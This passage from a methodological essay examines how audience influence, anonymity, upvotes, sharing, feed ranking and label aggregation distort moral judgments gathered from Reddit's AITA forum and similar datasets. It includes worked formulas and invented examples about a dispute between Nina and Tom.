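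The second study was an experiment, so it gives better evidence about cause. Researchers told 102 students either that most earlier participants had considered an act extremely bad or that most had considered it not terribly bad. They asked the students not to conform. Students reported more outrage, and were more willing to fine the wrongdoer, when they believed others condemned the act. Their disgust and their empathy for the wrongdoer did not clearly change.

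The effect on outrage was small. What students heard about others' views accounted for about 2 percent of the variation, compared with 33 percent for whether the act generally provoked mild or moderate outrage. The students may also have adjusted their answers more than their feelings, despite the instruction. But if even part of the change was in their feelings, a researcher can't correct for an audience's influence by confirming that people meant what they wrote.

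This influence also weakens the case for averaging many comments, because commenters who have read the same angry replies don't make independent errors. Suppose a researcher wants to know how angry people would have been on their own. If *σ* is again the typical error for one person and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error in an average of *n* people is no longer *σ*/√*n* but:

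*σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)*

With a *σ* of 2 and a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error for 10,000 people is 0.63 points instead of 0.02, and adding more people barely reduces it. A researcher would learn more from several smaller groups that had not read one another's comments.

Whether the researcher should want reactions formed in isolation depends on the theory. Hume thought that people correct their partial views by meeting disagreement, so he would not simply prefer readers' reactions from before they saw any replies. But changing your mind because someone points out that Tom couldn't afford the movers is different from getting angrier because 80 people have typed YTA. A researcher could show some participants the replies with reasons and others only the count of verdicts, to see how much the count alone affects them.

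### What anonymity removes

If people condemn others partly to improve their reputations, anonymity should reduce condemnation, because an unknown writer gets no lasting credit. But anonymity also protects writers from the consequences of what they say, which makes it safer to admit sympathy for Nina and to be cruel to her. These effects work against each other, so the theory alone can't predict whether anonymous comments will be harsher.

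The psychologist John Suler used the term "online disinhibition effect" for people's tendency to show less restraint on the internet. He distinguished a benign form, in which people reveal fears or show unusual kindness, from a toxic form, in which they threaten and insult. The benign form could help researchers who study moral reactions, since a man who feels relieved when his demanding father dies might say so only to strangers.

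Toxic disinhibition would be a serious problem if it made people write insults that didn't reflect their moral reactions. But disinhibition could also remove politeness that had been hiding real anger, so harsher writing is not necessarily less accurate. *Who sparks online flames?* lists online disinhibition as one of several traits that earlier studies linked to hostile posting, and criticizes most of those studies for examining one trait at a time. Such studies can't show how much disinhibition contributes compared with, say, an aggressive personality.

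There is better evidence that social disapproval can restrain people. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a field experiment in which the political scientist Kevin Munger sent rebukes to Twitter users who had abused Clinton or Trump. The rebukes came from accounts that seemed to belong to someone in the user's own party. Moral rebukes, such as a reminder that opponents have feelings, reduced the users' incivility. Some hostility evidently depends on people believing that their own side won't object.

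People who comment under their real names can be more aggressive than those who comment anonymously. Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey found this in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), which examined more than half a million comments on a German petition website. They argue that people see such aggression as enforcing a social norm. Someone who attacks a disgraced politician in front of fellow campaigners may be proud to sign the comment, and gets credit for it only if others know who wrote it.

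The finding doesn't show that requiring real names would make people more aggressive, because writers chose whether to appear by name, and those with the strongest convictions may have been the most willing to do so. Petition signers also mostly agree with one another, so a named writer on a petition has less to fear than someone who posts an angry comment where an employer might read it.

Most AITA users are somewhere between named and anonymous. A lasting pseudonym doesn't identify them to colleagues, but it carries a history of comments, a score and sometimes one of the forum's honorary titles. Regular users can therefore care a good deal about their pseudonym's reputation, and calling them anonymous would hide the incentive most likely to affect their verdicts. Votes may also teach them which comments succeed.

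A throwaway account removes most of that history. Posters often have a good reason to use one, since a relative might recognize the story, and they may admit things they would never post from their main account. But they can also invent a story without risking their reputation. For commenters, a throwaway makes it easier both to defend an unpopular poster and to abuse one. Researchers should record whether each throwaway belongs to a poster or a commenter, because the two groups have different things to hide.

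### Whether the internet makes people hostile

According to the mismatch hypothesis, people evolved to deal with others face to face and behave badly online because they lack the usual restraints, such as seeing the other person wince. A strong version holds that almost anyone can become hostile after logging on. If so, online condemnation would be a poor guide to how the same people react to wrongs offline.

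The political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen tested this idea in the United States and Denmark and found that people who were hostile in online political discussions were also hostile offline. Bor, Marie and colleagues extended the research to 15,202 people in 30 countries in *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026). The standardized association between online and offline hostility was 0.77 overall and above 0.5 in every country. Willingness to take risks for status was also associated with online hostility, but less strongly (0.32).

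These figures are self-reported. Someone who freely admits to bad behaviour, or exaggerates it, may do so for both settings, which would inflate the association. But Bor and colleagues cite research showing that such self-reports correlate well with actual behaviour. They also mention a Danish study that found people with more hostile tweets had more criminal convictions.

The association between online and offline hostility means that at least some of the same people are hostile in both settings. People could still be more hostile online in general, because a change that affects everyone equally leaves the correlation unchanged. A researcher would need to compare how hostile people are in each setting, as well as which people are hostile.

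People perceive online political discussions as much more hostile than face-to-face ones. Bor and colleagues attribute much of this to visibility, since users see attacks on other people and groups they feel close to. A man who might offend eight guests at a dinner party can offend thousands of people online without being any angrier. Online hostility also varied considerably between countries and was higher in less democratic and more unequal ones. People in many of these countries use the same global platforms, so the technology can't be the whole explanation.

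This is moderately reassuring for researchers who use moral text. The person who writes cruel comments about Nina is probably harsh in person too, so the comments may reveal a real disposition. But Bor and colleagues studied political hostility, not whether people condemn the same acts online and offline. Someone could be equally rude in both settings but judge broken promises differently in each.

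### Four settings compared

The table below applies this evidence to four settings where a researcher might collect reactions to Nina's story. The distortions are predictions, and their size will vary with the topic and the audience.

| Setting | Who can judge the writer | Distortion to expect | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | Friends, relatives and employers | Too much condemnation that the writer's circle approves of, and too few unpopular or embarrassing reactions | Compare how the writer judges the same conduct by allies and opponents |
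| Lasting pseudonym | Other users who recognize the account | Verdicts that follow the forum's norms, sometimes in harsher words than the writer would use in person | Compare the account's verdicts in different forums, and those given before and after a majority was visible |
| Throwaway account | Readers of that thread only | More honest admissions, but also more cruelty and invention | Compare throwaway and lasting accounts in threads about similar conflicts |
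| Private survey | The researcher | Answers that suit the researcher, and some remaining concern for reputation | Vary the wording, and vary whether participants first have a chance to show generosity |

Comparisons between existing accounts can mislead, because people choose which kind of account to comment from. If throwaway comments are crueller, anonymity may have made the writers cruel, or cruel people may be more likely to use throwaways. To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit AITA users, show them Nina's story, and randomly assign each to comment under their real name, their usual pseudonym or a new account. Participants would also report privately how angry they were.

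If the groups gave different verdicts but reported the same anger, the audience probably changed what they were willing to write. If their reported anger also differed, the audience may have changed their feelings too. People may report anger that matches their verdict in order to seem consistent, so the researchers should ask half of each group about their anger before they write. They should first tell these participants which account they will use, because expecting an audience may be enough to change how angry people feel.

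## Allowing for rewards and ranking

Suppose a commenter calls Nina "toxic" and gets 2,000 upvotes. The upvotes may encourage the commenter to use harsher words next time. Readers may share the comment with friends while ignoring milder ones, and Reddit's software may show the thread to more people. These are all forms of amplification, which is any process on a platform that makes some expressions more frequent or more visible. A researcher has to treat them differently, because learning from upvotes changes what people write, while sharing and ranking mainly change who reads it.

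### Learning what gets rewarded

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares lead people to express more outrage. They first trained a program to find outrage in millions of tweets, using 26,000 examples from five public controversies. These included Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court and United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane.

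Human annotators decided which tweets expressed moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish. Five liberals and five conservatives rated each of the 16,000 Kavanaugh tweets, and trained experts rated the other 10,000.

The program matched the human labels 75 percent of the time. About 44 percent of the examples contained outrage, so labeling every example "no outrage" would have been right 56 percent of the time. The program was useful but made many mistakes. It was also trained on readers' judgments, and readers often misjudge what a writer felt. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion.

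They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about Kavanaugh, and the other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines. For each user, they checked whether the likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted how many outraged tweets the user posted the next day. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received.

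When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. For someone who posts one outraged tweet a day, that is about one extra outraged tweet every five to seven weeks, even if the doubled feedback continues. But the figure may understate how much people learn in total. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

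These data can't establish that the likes caused the outrage. A growing scandal could bring a user more likes today and give them more to be angry about tomorrow. Brady and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for events on particular days, which makes this explanation less likely, but they don't claim that the tweets alone show causation.

People may also learn to express outrage by watching others. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. Likes had less influence on these users, who could see from their feeds that outrage was normal. Again, it is unclear which causes which, because people who are often outraged may choose to follow extreme accounts.

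To test causation more directly, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets. One group saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, while the other saw only neutral ones. Everyone then chose 30 times between sharing an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received. Participants could earn a bonus by collecting likes.

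In the first experiment, outraged tweets received more likes in both groups. On their first choice, before any feedback, people who had seen mostly outrage favoured outraged tweets by about 5 to 1, while the neutral group favoured neutral tweets by about 1.7 to 1. Both groups then shifted toward outrage as they received likes. The odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by about 10 percent per choice in the neutral group and about 4 percent in the outrage group.

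In the second experiment, participants were rewarded with likes for choosing the kind of tweet that was normal in their network. Those in the neutral group learned to choose neutral tweets at least as readily as those in the outraged group learned to choose outraged ones. So likes can also teach restraint when the audience rewards it.

The experiments show that people can quickly work out what an audience wants. They are weaker evidence about how people normally behave, because participants had a financial reason to seek likes and shared other people's words instead of writing their own. They also don't show that anyone became angrier. If people learn to sound more outraged without feeling more outraged, readers will overestimate how outraged people are, and so will researchers who take the text at face value.

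Rewards can have different effects over different periods. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* used a list of 1,598 slurs and similar terms to find hate speech on Parler. When a hateful post got more upvotes than its writer usually received, the writer's next post was slightly less likely to contain hate. Over the following week, though, upvotes predicted more hate. The two results may differ because people often post again before most of the upvotes arrive. For comments, upvotes also predicted more hate over the following week, but less hate over three and six months. Hate speech isn't the same as moral outrage, but these results are a reason not to assume that every upvote makes a writer harsher.

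### Which messages people pass on

Readers also affect which moral expressions spread. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", and found that each additional one in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. They called this "moral contagion".

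*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) reproduced the result with the original data, then tested it on six other collections of tweets. Before adjustment for factors such as the writer's follower count, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, these words predicted fewer retweets. After adjustment, the COVID-19 result disappeared.

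They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. These letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. A count of the letters alone predicted retweets better than a count of moral-emotional words in five collections. When the original model also counted words that were only moral or only emotional, it predicted retweets better than the letters did in four collections.

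A Z in a message is not a plausible reason to retweet it, so the letters presumably happen to occur more often in tweets that spread for other reasons. The same could be true of moral-emotional words. Burton and colleagues also showed that both results could change with reasonable analysis choices, such as whether to drop the ten or the thousand most shared tweets. Their objection is strong against treating the correlation as proof of a cause, but it doesn't show that moral language has no effect. They acknowledge that laboratory work seems to support such an effect.

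Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a replication and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The replication covered 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15 percent per word. The meta-analysis covered 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million messages. It gave an incidence rate ratio of 1.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.20, compared with the ratio of 1.20 that Brady and colleagues had found in 2017. (A summary on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School gives 1.12, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.19.)

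An incidence rate ratio compares expected counts, in this case numbers of shares. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 1.13 is for each additional moral-emotional word, so the effect multiplies. If *b* is the expected number of shares for a message with no such words, *r* is the ratio and *m* is the number of moral-emotional words:

*expected shares = b × rᵐ*

For three moral-emotional words, the model predicts about 44 percent more shares (1.13 × 1.13 × 1.13 ≈ 1.44), with a confidence interval of 19 to 73 percent. The 1.13 applies to each word, so treating it as the effect of using any moral-emotional language would badly underestimate the prediction for a message full of it. The calculation assumes that every extra word has the same proportional effect, which is unlikely to hold for a message with 20 of them.

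Suppose 1,000 messages contain three moral-emotional words each, another 1,000 contain none, and the plain ones get ten shares each on average. The plain messages then get 10,000 shares and the others about 14,400. Moral-emotional language appears in half of the original messages but 59 percent of the shares, so a researcher who collects shares instead of original messages would overestimate how common it is.

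The meta-analysis makes it hard to dismiss the correlation as an accident of three topics, but something else could still explain it because the combined studies are correlational. The range of topics is also narrow. According to Tech Policy Press, the replication used five contentious American topics, including the Kavanaugh hearings, the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks during the pandemic.

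The size of the effect depends on how researchers identify moral language. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a note on work in progress at Oxford, reanalysed all nine collections from the 2017 study and the critique. Moral content identified by a language model instead of a word list predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine. The ratio rose from 1.15 to 3.35 for COVID-19 and from 0.91 to 1.92 for #MeToo, where the relationship changed from negative to positive.

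These larger ratios probably don't mean that the effect per word is three times as big as earlier studies found, because a word list counts words, while the language model seems to have classified whole messages. Five of the word-list ratios are also identical to those Burton and colleagues reported for moral-emotional words, although Cheng and colleagues describe their ratios as measuring moral content separately from emotion. And the language model was only slightly more accurate than the word lists at classifying tweets as moral or not (72 percent versus 68 to 70 percent). The note is therefore weak evidence about the true size of the effect, though it is good evidence that the choice of measure matters.

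Moral language may also spread more widely in some disputes than in others. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, reports that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. Most AITA threads are about blaming individuals, so there is some reason to expect moral language to spread widely there.

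### What algorithms choose to show

Many platforms rank posts by predicting which ones a user will like, share, reply to or linger over. Researchers study the effects of this engagement ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown a user, mixed them together and asked the user about each one. Tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. (A standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from one another.) Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier after reading the algorithm's choices,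 but by only 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. The ranking therefore increased the anger expressed in tweets more than the anger readers felt.

Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm as only slightly more welcome than those in the chronological feed, and its political tweets as less welcome. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. A feed based on stated preferences would therefore also be a poor sample of public opinion.

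Ranking can also affect readers' feelings directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in participants' feeds for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger while using the site, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. The difference in emotions was no longer significant in a survey after the experiment. The changes also didn't significantly affect how many posts and replies participants wrote, though this count doesn't measure their tone.

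The largest of these experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), used X's own settings and randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved toward conservative positions on some current issues, but they did not become more hostile to the other party. People who switched away from the algorithm showed no comparable change.

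Part of the reason seems to be that the algorithm affected whom people followed. Those who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A sample of posts from users' chronological feeds may therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence on whom they follow.

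The findings of one audit of a platform may not hold for long. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds on X and found an average drop of 1.5 retweets per user, but the switch increased engagement in about a third of the months. Platforms also change their algorithms without telling anyone.

On Reddit, a post's position affects how many people open it, even if they think no better of it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of r/popular, the page visitors see when logged out. They rotated the same ten posts through different positions and asked participants which ones they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that someone would choose it by about 40 percent. If 30 percent of people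 would choose a post at the top, only about 20 percent would choose it lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, and position did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was.

### Full archives and filtered collections

These mechanisms affect stored text differently. A full archive contains every post and comment researchers could retrieve, however few votes it received. A filtered collection keeps only text that did well, such as the highest-scoring comments or most popular threads.

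A full archive avoids most of the effects of ranking and sharing, since a comment that nobody upvoted counts as much as one with 2,000 upvotes, but the effects of learning remain. If a commenter has learned to write "toxic" where she would once have written "thoughtless", the archive contains "toxic". A collection filtered by votes contains the same learned language and also leaves out comments that voters didn't like.

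In an invented example, 100 people comment on Nina's story. If nobody had ever received an upvote, 30 of them would have written outraged comments. Ten more have learned to write that way from their experience on the forum. A researcher then keeps only comments above a certain score, which leaves half of the outraged comments and a quarter of the measured ones.

| Collection | Outraged comments | Measured comments | Share outraged |
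|---|---|---|---|
| What people would have written without rewards | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Full archive | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Comments that pass the vote filter | 20 | 15 | 57% |

The formula for silent readers also describes the last step. In *s = kq / (kq + 1 − q)*, *q* is now the outraged share of the archive, 0.4, and *k* is how many times as likely an outraged comment is to pass the filter, which is 2. That gives 0.8 / 1.4, so 57 percent of the comments that pass are outraged. A researcher had to guess *k* for silent readers but can calculate it here, because the archive includes the comments that did not pass. Anyone who publishes a filtered collection could therefore report how the filter changed the mix of comments.

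This kind of calculation can't recover the first row, because nobody has the comments people would have written without rewards. The best substitute may be to compare each account's earliest comments with its later ones. Comparing newcomers with regulars is less reliable, because people who enjoy harsh judgment may be the ones who stay. Even someone's first comment may follow norms they learned from months of reading the forum.

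AITA collections often mix individual verdicts with verdicts selected by votes. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) uses more than 30 million comments, each labelled with the verdict its writer chose, and more than 800,000 posts, each labelled with the verdict of its most popular comment. The post labels follow the forum's own rule for official verdicts, and anyone who used only these labels would lose the less popular verdicts on each post.

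Filters that aren't based on votes can still select for popularity. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, kept only AITA posts with at least 50 comments, to make sure people had really discussed them. That left 7,500 posts with about 1.26 million verdicts. The rule was sensible for their purpose, but a post that few people saw had little chance of getting 50 comments.

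For the same reason, ranking still has some effect on even a full archive. The archive keeps threads that Reddit showed to few people, but those threads contain fewer comments, so a researcher who pools all comments gives most weight to the threads that Reddit promoted. Giving each thread equal weight largely corrects this. But if a thread on r/popular drew visitors who judge differently from AITA's regulars, equal weighting can't correct for that difference.

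### From political posts to advice forums

Most of this research is about American politics on Twitter, where people condemn public figures in front of followers who tend to agree with them, whereas AITA commenters judge strangers they know only from a post. Some of the findings should still apply to AITA, but the numerical estimates probably won't.

Learning from rewards is the most likely to carry over. The 2021 study found nearly the same effect in people who had tweeted about United Airlines, a dispute that didn't divide people by party. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) analysed 11 million Reddit posts and compared people who received many upvotes or a paid award with similar people who didn't. The rewarded users' later posts scored 57 percent higher, and highly upvoted users also posted more often and had fewer posts removed by moderators.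 Newcomers' posting frequency and removals changed the most. The researchers matched users instead of assigning rewards at random, so the rewarded users may already have been better writers. If the effect is real, it suggests that people on Reddit learn what their community likes, but it doesn't show that the community likes outrage.

Reddit also has downvotes, which Twitter lacked in the 2021 study. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), which used data from the commenting service Disqus, reports that negative votes changed people's behaviour much more than positive ones. People who received them were also more likely to rate others negatively afterwards. An AITA user whose defence of Nina is downvoted may therefore learn to keep quiet or join in criticising her, and may start to downvote others.

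AITA voters may favor the angriest comments, the fairest or the funniest. To test whether harsher comments score higher, a researcher could compare comments that give the same verdict in the same thread at about the same time. The comparison has to allow for vote herding, in which early votes attract later ones. If harsh comments score no higher than mild ones, there is little reason to think that AITA commenters learn from votes to exaggerate their outrage.

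The estimates of moral contagion apply less well to AITA. They are based on retweets, and AITA commenters mostly reply to a post instead of passing it on. An upvote resembles a retweet in making a comment more visible, but the voter risks nothing and isn't named. The estimated 1.13-fold increase in retweets for each moral-emotional word therefore shouldn't be used to predict an AITA comment's score.

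The ranking results from X describe that platform's algorithm in 2023 and 2024, and its tendency to promote political activists has no clear equivalent on AITA. The position effect that Chan and colleagues found is more relevant, because they used Reddit's layout and posts on many subjects.

Popular posts on advice forums also seem to differ from viral political ones. Botzer and colleagues trained a program on AITA verdicts and applied it to ten other Reddit forums, including ones for relationship advice and confessions. Posts tended to score higher when the top comment judged the poster favourably. The researchers argue that favourable judgments raise scores, since people write posts before anyone votes on them, but a sympathetic style of writing could produce both the favourable judgment and the higher score.

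They suggest that personal stories don't provoke the same group loyalties as political news. That is probably right about party loyalty, although AITA commenters are slightly more lenient toward posters of their own gender. Botzer and colleagues found that many of the posts judged favourably described how someone had wronged the poster. The comments often combined sympathy for the poster with outrage at the other person, much as Carson's commenters were outraged at his parents.

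Favourably judged posts also tend to score higher, so a collection of popular threads is likely to contain too many stories about other people's wrongdoing and too few honest confessions. That would make it a poor source for studying how people respond to guilt. Much of the outrage would also appear in comments marked NTA ("not the asshole"), so a researcher who looked for anger only in comments condemning the poster would miss it.

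## Turning forum verdicts into a single label

An AITA thread can contain thousands of verdicts, but researchers who train or test a model on these threads often want one label per post. To produce it, they have to choose which threads to keep, which comments to count, how to combine the verdicts, whether to weight them by votes, and what to store. Any of these choices can change who is judged to be in the wrong.

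Suppose Nina cancelled on moving day, and Tom then told their mutual friends that she had abandoned him for a concert. Nina was humiliated and said he should have spoken to her first. Tom asks AITA whether he was wrong to tell people. Fifty comments answer his post directly, and 13 replies to other comments also contain a verdict code.

| Code | Direct comments | Replies with a code | Total score of direct comments | Highest single score |
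|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA (Tom is not at fault) | 20 | 3 | 1,500 | 400 |
| YTA (Tom is at fault) | 16 | 10 | 1,900 | 700 |
| ESH (everyone is at fault) | 9 | 0 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| NAH (no one is at fault) | 3 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| INFO (more information needed) | 2 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

### From a thread to a label

Tom's thread would pass most filters for length and activity but fail one for agreement. ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, deliberately excludes cases that divide people. Labels for clear cases are more reliable, but a model trained only on them gets no training on disputes like Tom's, and anyone who used the collection to measure moral agreement would overestimate it.

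Keeping small threads causes a different problem, because the majority in a small thread may not match the majority of the forum. In *Scruples*, the median story has eight verdicts. Suppose 60 percent of a forum's potential commenters would clear a poster and 40 percent would blame them. If eight of them comment at random, most will blame the poster 17 percent of the time, and they will split evenly another 23 percent of the time. If 80 percent would clear the poster, most of the eight will blame them only about 1 percent of the time.

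The researcher must next choose which comments to count. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct answers to the post, partly to keep the verdicts more independent of one another. In Tom's thread, NTA leads by 20 to 16 among direct answers, but YTA leads by 26 to 23 if replies are included. Counting only direct answers is the better choice here, because people who reply are often arguing with a particular comment, and some may already have given a verdict.

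A program then has to find the codes. When Lourie and colleagues checked their program by hand, it had found 94 percent of the NTA verdicts, but only 86 percent of the NAH verdicts and 78 percent of the requests for more information. Their counts therefore slightly understate how often commenters blamed nobody or asked for more information.

Many researchers also merge the codes into two classes. Hou and colleagues combined YTA with ESH, because both blame the poster, and NTA with NAH, because neither does, and they dropped INFO. In Tom's thread, this gives 25 verdicts against him and 23 for him, which changes the label from "not at fault" to "at fault". In an analysis that also considered the other person in the conflict, they dropped ESH and NAH, which would clear Tom again by 20 to 16.

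Merging can even produce a combination of judgments that few people hold. Of the 48 commenters who gave a verdict, 25 blame Tom. If NTA means the other person is at fault, 29 blame Nina. A majority therefore blames each of them, but only 9 of the 48 blame both. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A researcher who stored separate labels for Tom and Nina would seem to have found that the forum blames both, when most commenters blamed only one.

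Using votes changes the label again. The highest-scoring comment is coded ESH, so the forum's official judgment is that everyone is at fault, although only nine commenters said so. Adding up the scores for each code gives YTA. Total scores include readers who vote without commenting, but one reader can upvote ten comments, and early comments have more time to collect votes. A researcher should use the top comment as the label if the goal is to predict the official judgment, and count each commenter once if the goal is to know what commenters thought.

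Finally, the researcher can store either the winning code alone or the whole distribution, in this case 40 percent NTA, 32 percent YTA, 18 percent ESH, 6 percent NAH and 4 percent INFO. The distribution preserves the disagreement and lets other people merge the codes differently. It still covers only commenters, so it doesn't correct for readers who stayed silent.

Percentages alone also hide how much evidence there is. If *p* is the share of commenters who blame the poster and *n* is the number of commenters, the typical sampling error in *p* is:

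*√(p(1 − p) / n)*

When commenters split evenly, the estimated share for each verdict has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with eight commenters and 1.8 points with 800. It is therefore best to store the number of verdicts for each code.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether a model learns better from the full distribution of verdicts than from the majority label. They scored predictions by cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to verdicts that people gave. For the better of their two language models, the penalty fell from 1.043 with majority labels to 1.027 with distributions. They estimated that predicting the exact split of opinion on each story would score 0.735, so using distributions closed only about 5 percent of the gap. Treating every verdict as a separate training example removed the benefit, probably because some stories had thousands more verdicts than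 others and dominated the training.

### How the forum shapes the verdicts

Even a perfect count of the verdicts would reflect whatever influenced the commenters. They know only Tom's version of events. If he left out that he had told Nina he could easily afford movers, all 50 commenters judged without that fact, and another 5,000 would too. In a sample of *Scruples* verdicts, 54 percent blamed only the other person and 30 percent blamed only the author. The gap may exist because authors tell their stories in their own favour, or because people mostly post when they are in the right. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask both people in a conflict to describe it, then randomly assign each reader one of the two accounts.

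The question "Am I the asshole?" is also about character, but a dataset may present the answers as judgments of an act. One commenter may think Tom had every right to tell his friends the truth but was petty to do it, and answer YTA. Another may think telling them was wrong but forgivable after what Nina did, and answer NTA. *Scruples* converts these answers to "author is wrong" and "other is wrong", which misrepresents both commenters. A researcher could measure the problem by asking half of a group of readers whether Tom is an asshole and the other half whether he acted wrongly.

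The forum's rules limit what commenters can say. The forum has five main codes, plus versions of YTA and NTA for things the poster hasn't done yet, but none of them expresses degree. A commenter who finds Tom slightly thoughtless and one who finds him vicious both type YTA. Moderators also remove abusive comments, so if most of the abuse is aimed at Tom, he will look less widely condemned than he was. The forum also tells posters to accept the judgment they receive, which may discourage Tom from supplying facts that would help him.

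Commenters can usually see earlier answers and their scores too. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a social news site an upvote or a downvote. The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. Other users largely corrected the false downvotes.

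Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger found a different pattern on Reddit in 2017. A random upvote raised posts' final scores by 11 percent on average but had no clear effect on comments. A random downvote lowered comments' final scores by 37 percent. Early downvotes could therefore push the ESH comment down Tom's thread and change the official judgment, even if nobody changed their mind about Tom.

These experiments concern votes, so they give more reason to distrust labels based on scores than labels based on counts of commenters. Other researchers have shown forum opinion to survey participants to test whether seeing it also changes their verdicts. Reddit lets moderators hide scores and show comments in random order, so a researcher should record whether a forum did this and for how long.

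### Who judges whom

Verdicts also depend on how much the commenter has in common with the poster. Besides the leniency of about 3 points toward posters of the same gender, Hou and colleagues found that commenters favoured posters close to their own age. Their estimates come from 126,716 comments and adjust for each post's topic, length and score and for differences between individual posts and commenters. A 20-year-old was about 1 point more likely to clear another 20-year-old than to clear a 30-year-old. This age effect was weaker among older commenters and no longer statistically significant at age 38.

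The researchers also used a language model to rate how much empathy each comment expressed. Commenters who shared the poster's gender were 2.4 points more likely to express warmth or concern and 1.7 points more likely to show that they understood the poster's experience. Being close in age had similar but smaller effects, which were stronger among older commenters. Older people apparently showed sympathy for people their own age more through words than through verdicts, so a dataset that kept only the verdict codes would miss it.

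These are measures of expressed empathy, as detected by a language model. In a hand-checked sample of 200 comments, the model found 94 percent of the expressions of understanding but only 65 percent of the expressions of warmth or concern. The study is also correlational. People choose which posts to comment on, and a woman who comments on another woman's post may have been through something similar.

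Because women wrote most of the comments, a woman's post would get a share of NTA verdicts about 2 percentage points higher than a man's if everything else were equal. Hou and colleagues mention an analysis by Lorenzo Betti and colleagues that found no gender bias in the forum's judgments. Both results can be true, for example if commenters are slightly more lenient toward men in general. A 2-point difference rarely changes a label, but in Tom's thread it amounts to about one of the 48 verdicts, enough to turn a 25 to 23 split into a tie.

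### Three datasets and their sources

*Scruples* contains AITA's verdicts, unlike most of the influential datasets built from the forum. Its main part, Anecdotes, has 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts from commenters. For each story, Lourie and colleagues stored the number of verdicts under each code and the most common code.

The other part, Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of short descriptions taken from post titles. At least five workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the less ethical act in each pair. In one pair, all five judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The researchers had first screened workers for reliability, measured by how well they agreed with one another. This removes people who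 click at random, but it may also remove careful people with unusual moral views.

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, used the forum only as a source of situations. They collected 104,000 one-sentence prompts, including about 30,000 AITA titles and 32,000 titles from a Reddit forum for confessions. The rest came from short stories and the "Dear Abby" advice column. Paid workers wrote one to five short rules of thumb for each prompt, as if explaining social norms to a five-year-old. One rule is that running a blender at five in the morning is rude.

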